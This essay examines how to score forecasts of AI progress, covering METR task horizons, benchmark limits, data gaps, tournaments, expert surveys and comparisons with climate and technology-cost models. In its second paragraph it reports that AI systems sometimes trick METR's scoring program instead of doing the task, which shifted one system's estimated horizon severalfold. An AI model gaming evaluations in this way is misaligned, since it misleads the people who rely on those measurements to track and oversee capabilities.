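Scoring a forecast requires measuring what happened, which is getting harder for AI capability. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure task horizons above 16 hours. Kokotajlo's threshold for automated coding is a task horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours, at 80% success. That is at least seven more doublings, which would take 28 months at four months each. Unless METR or someone else builds longer tests, nobody will be able to check the most important part of the forecast.

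Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because a system sometimes tricks the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating. The highest figure is over four doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

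Tests with a maximum score can hide progress as systems approach that maximum. On MMLU, a broad exam, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, compared with about 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report that many leading systems have since scored in the high 80s. Someone who extended the MMLU trend would conclude that progress had nearly stopped. Sarma and colleagues also describe a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the questions in training.

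Indexes that combine many tests stay useful for longer than single tests, but they can differ on the size of a change. Epoch AI found that growth in its Capabilities Index sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's task horizons sped up by 40% that October. A model that predicted a 60% acceleration would be too low by one measure and too high by the other. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind its index, so forecasters should keep the old version of the data to score old predictions.

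Biological Anchors failed because it underestimated the rate of algorithmic progress, but the actual rate is still uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates for language models, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 6 to 8 months, a gain of roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets 16- to 60-fold a year from models released between 2023 and 2025. It tracks how quickly later developers can match an existing system with less compute. That rate looks very high if the first system to reach a level used compute inefficiently, as critics say of Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which strongly influence the result. Cotra's figure of 1.3-fold a year is too low by any of these estimates, but the size of her error depends on which one is right.

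### An audit of the public record

Fabricio Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), his single-author preprint, covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. He selected the systems himself, so his percentages describe that sample and not the whole field.

Most models of AI progress need a link between compute and capability. Checking that link requires systems with data on both, but Costa found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR task horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a task horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those from 2026.

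Companies have become more secretive about compute as their systems have improved, so the missing systems are the ones a forecaster most needs. A forecaster who fits a curve to the remaining seven could easily mistake the habits of a few developers for a general pattern in AI progress.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample (73%) came from METR's task-horizon programme. Those 52 results share tasks and statistical methods, so a flaw in the tasks or the methods could affect all of them. Two forecasting models that both match METR's trend have therefore passed much the same test.

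METR's switch to a new set of tasks in January 2026 shows how changing the tasks can affect a forecast. Costa compared seven systems that METR had scored on both sets. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. On that estimate, a doubling time of 5.5 months on the old tasks becomes about 4.6 months on the new ones, with no change in the AI systems.

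Kokotajlo made a larger cut in April 2026, from 5.5 months to 4, and the AI Futures Project gave the faster trend on METR's new version as one of three reasons. By this rough calculation, the new tasks could explain more than half of his cut. The revision could still be right, since the new tasks may well measure progress better. But a hindcast that joined old scores to new ones would show an acceleration that was partly an artefact of the change in tasks. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems scored on both versions, instead of seven.

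He recommends that anyone who publishes a dated forecast also state which version of each measure it uses, which systems it uses to link compute to capability, and how they will score the forecast later. These details are easy to record at the time but very hard to reconstruct afterwards.

### Who checks the models

Sarma and colleagues at RAND conclude that nobody has independently validated the influential models of AI progress in the way that is normal in other high-stakes fields. A single team or person usually builds each model, and outside researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. They want funders to pay for this work at several institutions independent of the AI companies, including challenging the models' core assumptions and regularly comparing predictions with outcomes.

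There are partial exceptions. Titotal and other outsiders found faults in the code behind *AI 2027*, and Crox publicly rescored Davidson's inputs. Epoch AI published a critical review of *GATE* by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who considered some of its assumptions "fatal" because they in effect ignored AI that is faster or better than people. These efforts depended on volunteers or on the modellers' goodwill, and most examined a model only once, whereas weather forecasters compare their models with the weather every day.

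Expert criticism of a model's assumptions can't replace scoring its forecasts against what happened. Trent Kannegieter studied Davidson's report closely and, with Davidson's encouragement, published five arguments for later dates. Updating the model with Epoch AI's newer data on compute and algorithms has since moved its dates earlier.

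## Comparing its errors with those of other methods

A model that misses a date by five years may still be the best method available if every other method would have missed by more. Nobody has yet scored forecasts from simulations, surveys, tournaments and trend lines on the same question about AI, so the evidence comes from narrower comparisons and from other fields.

### What makes a comparison fair

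The methods' errors can be compared only if their forecasts cover the same event under the same assumptions. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) also had a median of 2047 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The matching dates don't show that the two groups agree, because the institute defined AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

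People who run a survey can misread their own question. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year panel of AI experts and superforecasters, originally reported some answers as the probabilities of different scenarios. The survey had asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario. If everyone expects 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress, the chance that most of the panel chooses it could be close to zero. The institute corrected the report after readers complained.

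The comparison should also use forecasts made at the same time, because later forecasters know more. The Metaculus crowd's date for general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a book's campaign website. Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 looks poor beside the crowd's 2023 forecast, but it is only a year later than the crowd's 2021 forecast.

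Lead time can distort a comparison in a similar way. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Someone who compared the superforecasters' 300-day forecasts with the others' 60-day forecasts would have found no difference in ability.

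Finally, each method's errors should be compared with those of a baseline that takes almost no effort, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". Farmer and Lafond offer their trend model as such a benchmark. It suits the purpose because a formula gives in advance how large its errors should be.

### The scores

For a quantity, the usual score is the log error:

log10(forecast / outcome)

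A log error of 0.3 means the forecast was twice the outcome, and a log error of 1 means it was ten times the outcome, so very different quantities can be compared on one scale. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives two examples from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters' median for carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the outcome was 0.01 million, a log error of 1.5. Their median for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the outcome was $7.50, a log error of −0.22.

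For a date, the error can be expressed as a share of the lead time:

|actual date − forecast date| / (forecast date − date of the forecast)

In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, a lead time of 22 years. If it still hasn't arrived by 2026, his error is at least 16 years, or 73% of that lead time, and it grows every year. Leaving out such unresolved predictions would make forecasters who named early dates look more accurate than they were. The score is also lopsided, because the error can't exceed 100% when an event comes early but has no limit when it comes late.

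For probabilities, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Stated ranges also need a coverage check, which tests whether about 80% of outcomes fall inside the 80% ranges.

Skill compares any of these errors with the baseline's. With squared log errors, for example:

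skill = 1 − (model's mean squared error / baseline's mean squared error)

Skill is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for a model that does as well as the baseline, and negative for one that does worse.

The record allows only a few direct comparisons:

| Comparison | Longest lead time scored |
|---|---|
| Trend lines and experience curves, costs of 51 technologies | 20 years |
| Statistical models and experts, costs of six energy technologies | 10 years |
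| Inputs to an AI forecasting model and earlier trends | 5 years |
| Tournament forecasters and simple rules, 38 questions | about 3 years |

### Trend lines against experience curves

An experience curve is about the simplest causal model of technological progress. Under Wright's law, proposed in 1936, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Under the rival trend line, a general form of Moore's law, the cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, regardless of production. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such laws with hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

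Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the two laws on 51 technologies, using the same kind of hindcasts as Farmer and Lafond. Their experience-curve forecasts had a large advantage because they used data on how much of each product companies later made, which no real forecaster could have known. Even so, the experience curve only slightly outperformed the trend line. The two methods' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

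This is because production usually grows at a fairly steady rate, and cumulative production grows more steadily still, since adding up the years smooths out the good and bad ones. For solar panels, the natural logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of cost fell by 0.380 for each unit of that rise. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.121 a year, the same as measuring the decline in cost directly, without reference to production.

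Much the same should be true of simulations driven by effective compute. As long as compute grows steadily, a model in which compute causes progress will make nearly the same forecasts as a trend line fitted to dates, so good forecasts won't show that the model's causal equations are right. Lafond and colleagues show that experience curves become more precise when past production growth has been erratic, because the changes make it easier to estimate how strongly cost responds to production. Modellers would likewise learn more from a boom and bust in AI chips than from another five years of smooth growth.

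If production drives down costs, a government can use an experience curve, but not a trend line, to work out what a subsidy for solar panels would achieve. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established this causal link, only a correlation. A simulation that predicts the effect of halving AI companies' compute also relies on a causal link, and accurate forecasts during steady growth don't test it.

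### Models against experts on energy costs

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues compared expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs, with four statistical methods that used either Wright's law or Moore's law. They generated forecasts for six energy technologies, starting from several past years, and checked them against costs in 2019.

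CMCC, a climate research institute involved in the work, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the outcome for five of the six technologies. Experts are overconfident outside energy too. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of old technology forecasts often find outcomes outside the stated ranges.

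For five of the six technologies, every approach produced cost forecasts that were too high. Meng and colleagues think government policies and social and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. Averaging the model and expert forecasts would not have helped much, since both erred in the same direction. Because the six technologies are related and the forecasts cover a single decade, they provide far fewer than six independent tests. CMCC reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models generally beat experts.

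### Predictions and surveys about AI

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A forecaster who says "in about 20 years" whatever the year isn't using much information about AI.

Because of a spreadsheet mistake, Armstrong and Sotala also claimed that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and people still repeat this claim. AI Impacts found, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, that the column they had used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction. Their data are therefore little help in judging whether expertise improves predictions.

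AI Impacts has since surveyed AI researchers directly. In its 2016 survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061. That date moved by only one year in the 2022 survey, then by 13 years in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between those last two surveys. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for full automation of labour moved by 48 years from the 2022 survey to the 2023 one.

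People should revise their forecasts in response to evidence, so the change isn't an error in itself. But the median should have moved less when ChatGPT arrived if the 2022 respondents had properly allowed for the possibility of such a system. The 2016 survey also covered narrower milestones, a few of which AI has since reached. Respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT could arguably do this by the end of 2022, so the forecast was off by three to four years, or roughly a third of the lead time. That is not a bad result for a ten-year forecast, but we can't judge the 2047 date from a handful of early milestones.

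### Tournaments and panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of those concerned results on AI tests. These are the probabilities that participants gave in 2022 to what then happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
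| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Both groups underestimated progress on all four tests, but the same advances in language models drove all four results, so the errors are closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

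Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

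Those rules had a fairly easy task, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of occurring each year. Until it happens, which takes 50 years on average, a forecaster who says 0% will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. In a ten-year tournament, the forecaster who says 0% has an 82% chance of winning.

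Participants' accuracy over three years also did not show whom to believe about the distant future, because it had almost no correlation with their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. The next batch of questions won't have answers until 2030.

More recent panels have made the same mistake about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts varied widely, though, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of hard programming problems by 2030.

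Not every group has underestimated progress on benchmarks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast in a survey for 2025 was about right on benchmark scores, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. This doesn't contradict the tournament, because a one-year forecast by people who follow AI closely is much easier to get right than a three-year forecast by people who mostly don't.

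In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow, as were Todd's own from March 2025. AI company leaders were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic. What they expected in six months took six to 18, which Todd calls a small error. The error is small in months, but it ranges from 0 to 200% of the lead time. If the same proportion held for a five-year forecast, the event could take 15 years, so a good record at six months is little reason to trust these leaders' forecasts about the 2030s.

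AI systems now compete with human forecasters. One won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, in September 2026. Hindustan Times points out that developers can give such a system a snapshot of old information and have it forecast past events repeatedly, which a person couldn't do without remembering the outcomes. In principle, this would allow thousands of ten-year hindcasts. But a language model trained on text from 2025 has already learned about events after 2015, and hiding newer articles from it doesn't remove that knowledge.

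### Ten to thirty years ahead

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed the evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and found very little usable evidence. Most old forecasts were too vague to judge or came without probabilities. Hardly anyone had compared them with a baseline, so even a high success rate could just mean the questions were easy.

Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins examined several hundred old technology forecasts in a 2013 paper and found that only the method and the lead time had a significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they looked less far ahead. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the reason wasn't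 clear from the data.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) looked at predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Expert assessors judged the predictions to be quite accurate overall, though accuracy differed greatly between information technology and technology meant to have physical effects. That is encouraging for a lead time of 20 to 30 years. But predicting that armies will use more drones is much easier than predicting the year when a drone will first do a particular thing, and a forecast of automated coding has to predict a year.

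The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in his early research that the accuracy of experts' geopolitical forecasts fell nearly to chance after five years. His 2023 study with three colleagues had more favourable results. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about slow-moving matters, such as nuclear proliferation and border changes, at lead times of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on proliferation but not on borders.

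Sempere reports a Brier score of 0.07 for the 25-year forecasts and says this "isn't terrible", but a low score is easy to get for rare events. If 7.6% of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 7.6% to every question also scores 0.07, without knowing anything about any particular country. The specialists' advantage over generalists is better evidence of knowledge, because both groups faced the same questions. These variables all change much more slowly than AI, so even a good record on borders would be weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of algorithms.

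### Climate models and World3

Climate models have the best long-range record of any comparable simulations. Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake, Tristan Abbott and Gavin Schmidt (2020) compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with observations, rising to 14 after the team accounted for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate.

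That adjustment is worth copying because a projection can have good physics and bad inputs, and a climate modeller can't be expected to know how much coal China will burn. James Hansen's 1988 projection showed warming that was too fast, mainly because its scenario had too much methane and too many refrigerant gases. Anyone scoring an AI model could likewise enter the compute that companies actually bought and check whether the equations then gave the right capabilities. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar distinction when it attributes the late date in Biological Anchors to an input.

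Climate models have several advantages that AI models lack:

- They rest on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, which held before anyone burned coal and will hold at any level of carbon dioxide. The link between effective compute and capability is a pattern in a few years of data.
- Temperature means the same thing in 1970 and 2020. AI researchers replace their tests every few years.
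- Nature runs experiments. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, Hansen's group forecast a temporary cooling of about half a degree, and it came.
- The oceans warm slowly, which keeps the climate from changing course quickly. A new training method can spread through the AI industry within months.
- Dozens of groups run separate models on the same scenarios and publish the results side by side.

World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), is a more worrying comparison. It links population, industry, food, resources and pollution for the whole world. In several of its scenarios, growth ends in collapse during the 21st century. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared four scenarios from the 2004 edition with data on ten variables. Pollution causes a collapse in one of the two scenarios that fitted best, and new technology prevents a collapse in the other.

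Herrington's result shows how little a good fit can prove. The scenarios had barely separated by 2020, so the data fitted both collapse and a fairly soft landing. The modellers had also updated some of the inputs for the 2004 edition, so only the years after that test a forecast. For pollution, she had to use proxies such as carbon dioxide. Simple trend lines might also have fitted decades of steady growth just as well. A model of AI progress that predicts explosive research feedback has the same problem, because its most important claim is about the years when its forecast departs from a trend that anyone could extend.

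### When a simulation should win

The clearest case of a simulation beating a trend line may be the climate scientist Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection of 0.57°C of warming by 2000. The actual figure was about 0.54°C. A line through the previous 30 years would have predicted roughly no warming, because global temperature had been flat or falling slightly since the 1940s. Manabe needed some luck to come that close, but he got the direction right because he knew that carbon dioxide was rising and that it traps heat.

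Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, makes a similar case about AI. He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level. But for tasks it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and people tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of the present kind. For example, in a 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected automation to depend on programmers writing explicit procedures for each job. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

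Erdil's main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The calculation starts from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumes that automating 23% of those would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Cost savings raise productivity on those tasks by about 18%, and multiplying 4.6% by 18% gives about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for slightly better language models, but says a ten-year forecast should also count tasks that today's systems can't do.

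Erdil's alternative starts from the premise that AI developers already have about as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and as much data for most tasks, but lack the right algorithm. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 FLOP of search. Erdil supposes that developers have used up to 10^30 FLOP so far and will have used a thousand times more by 2030. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10^30 and 10^45 on a logarithmic scale, the chance of finding the algorithm by 2030 is 3 orders of magnitude out of 15, or 20%. He halves this for uncertainty about the model, then adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

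No data support the assumption of an even spread over 15 orders of magnitude, so the 20% is only a rough guide. Moravec's failed forecast for 2010 also came from comparing computers with the brain. Still, Erdil is right that forecasters can't use a trend line to predict an ability until it has been measured at least twice.

One advantage of simple extrapolation is that a trend line has few settings a modeller could adjust, consciously or not, until the date looks plausible. It also doesn't require a forecast of what causes the trend, whereas a real user of an experience curve would have had to predict production before predicting cost. Lafond and colleagues note that fitting more than one parameter often makes forecasts worse when data series are as short as most of theirs, which typically had 10 to 20 years of data. METR's record of task horizons is shorter still, at seven years.

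*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a compromise for technologies too new to have a trend, developed by Sievert and colleagues (2024). They ask experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised, rather than what it will cost. They then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar answers. In tests on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. An AI forecaster could similarly ask programmers how quickly someone can check whether a task has been done correctly, and compare it with tasks that AI has already learned, but nobody knows yet whether that would work as well.

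### Finding the lead time at which skill reaches zero

A model's zero-skill lead time is the point beyond which it no longer beats the baseline. A modeller can look for it like this:

1. Run hindcasts from several past dates. At each date, also write down the baseline forecast, using only the trends that people had published by then.
2. Score both forecasts by log error at lead times of one year, two years and so on, with the same version of the measurements throughout.
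3. Calculate skill separately for each lead time, averaging the squared errors over the start dates.
4. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole start dates, because forecasts from one date share the same later events.
5. Find where skill passes from positive to negative. If it hasn't done so by the end of the record, report the longest lead time tested as a minimum.

The feedback toy model shows what to expect. Suppose the true strength of the feedback is e = 0.1, and a modeller thinks it is 0.15. The baseline is the current trend, threefold growth a year. Each year also brings a random shock of about 0.1 orders of magnitude that neither forecast can foresee. Typical errors, in orders of magnitude, would be:

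| Lead time | Trend line | Simulation | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 years | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 3 years | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 4 years | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| 5 years | 1.10 | 1.58 | −1.1 |

The simulation has almost no advantage over the trend line at one year, because the feedback hasn't had time to matter. Its skill is highest at three years and disappears at about four, when the error in the feedback strength cancels the benefit of modelling the feedback. With e set to 0.2, the simulation would do worse than the trend line at every lead time. A model's score after one year is therefore no reason to discard it or to trust its five-year forecasts.

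Real AI data allow one rough test at five years, using the growth rates that Astral Codex Ten gives for Cotra's forecast and for what happened. A forecaster in 2020 could instead have extended two published trends. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that compute in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing 11.5-fold a year. The study of AlexNet that Cotra used implied that algorithms were improving 1.7-fold a year. Over five years, the log errors would have been:

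| | Cotra's inputs | Trends published by 2020 | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | −0.6 | +2.5 | 0.95 |
| Algorithms | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Effective compute | −2.4 | +1.3 | about −2 |

Cotra correctly expected the growth of compute to slow down, and her forecast of that input was much more accurate than the trend line. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was less accurate than the trend line, which she had adjusted in the wrong direction. The trend lines were more accurate on effective compute, partly by luck, because one was much too high and the other too low, so their errors partly offset each other. Measured against a baseline of no growth, her inputs have a skill of 0.79, so whether her forecast looks good or bad depends on the baseline.

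The result for compute is fragile too, because it depends on the baseline. Sevilla's later estimate, a doubling every six months, would have been a much better baseline than OpenAI's, and Cotra's inputs would have been less accurate than it on compute as well. But nobody published that estimate until 2022. A single start date also isn't enough to find the lead time at which skill falls to zero. It only shows that for this model, or at least its inputs, skill against the trends of the time was already negative at five years.

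A modeller can still estimate how accurate the baseline will be over periods longer than the record. The cost of transistors fell quickly, with yearly fluctuations about half as large as the average yearly decline. If AI progress were equally erratic, the error formula from Lafond and colleagues, applied to seven years of data, would give a typical error of about half the expected progress at one year, a third at five years and 27% at ten. The ten-year error means missing a date ten years away by nearly three years. A simulation would have to do better than this to be worth the trouble, unless the trend breaks, which the formula doesn't allow for.

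The newer simulations' forecasts are too recent to test. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured progress against the scenario's own schedule, not a trend line, so its grade doesn't measure skill. The AI Futures Model dates from December 2025. If its skill followed the pattern of the toy example, comparing it with a trend line would be most informative at the end of 2028, several months after Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding.
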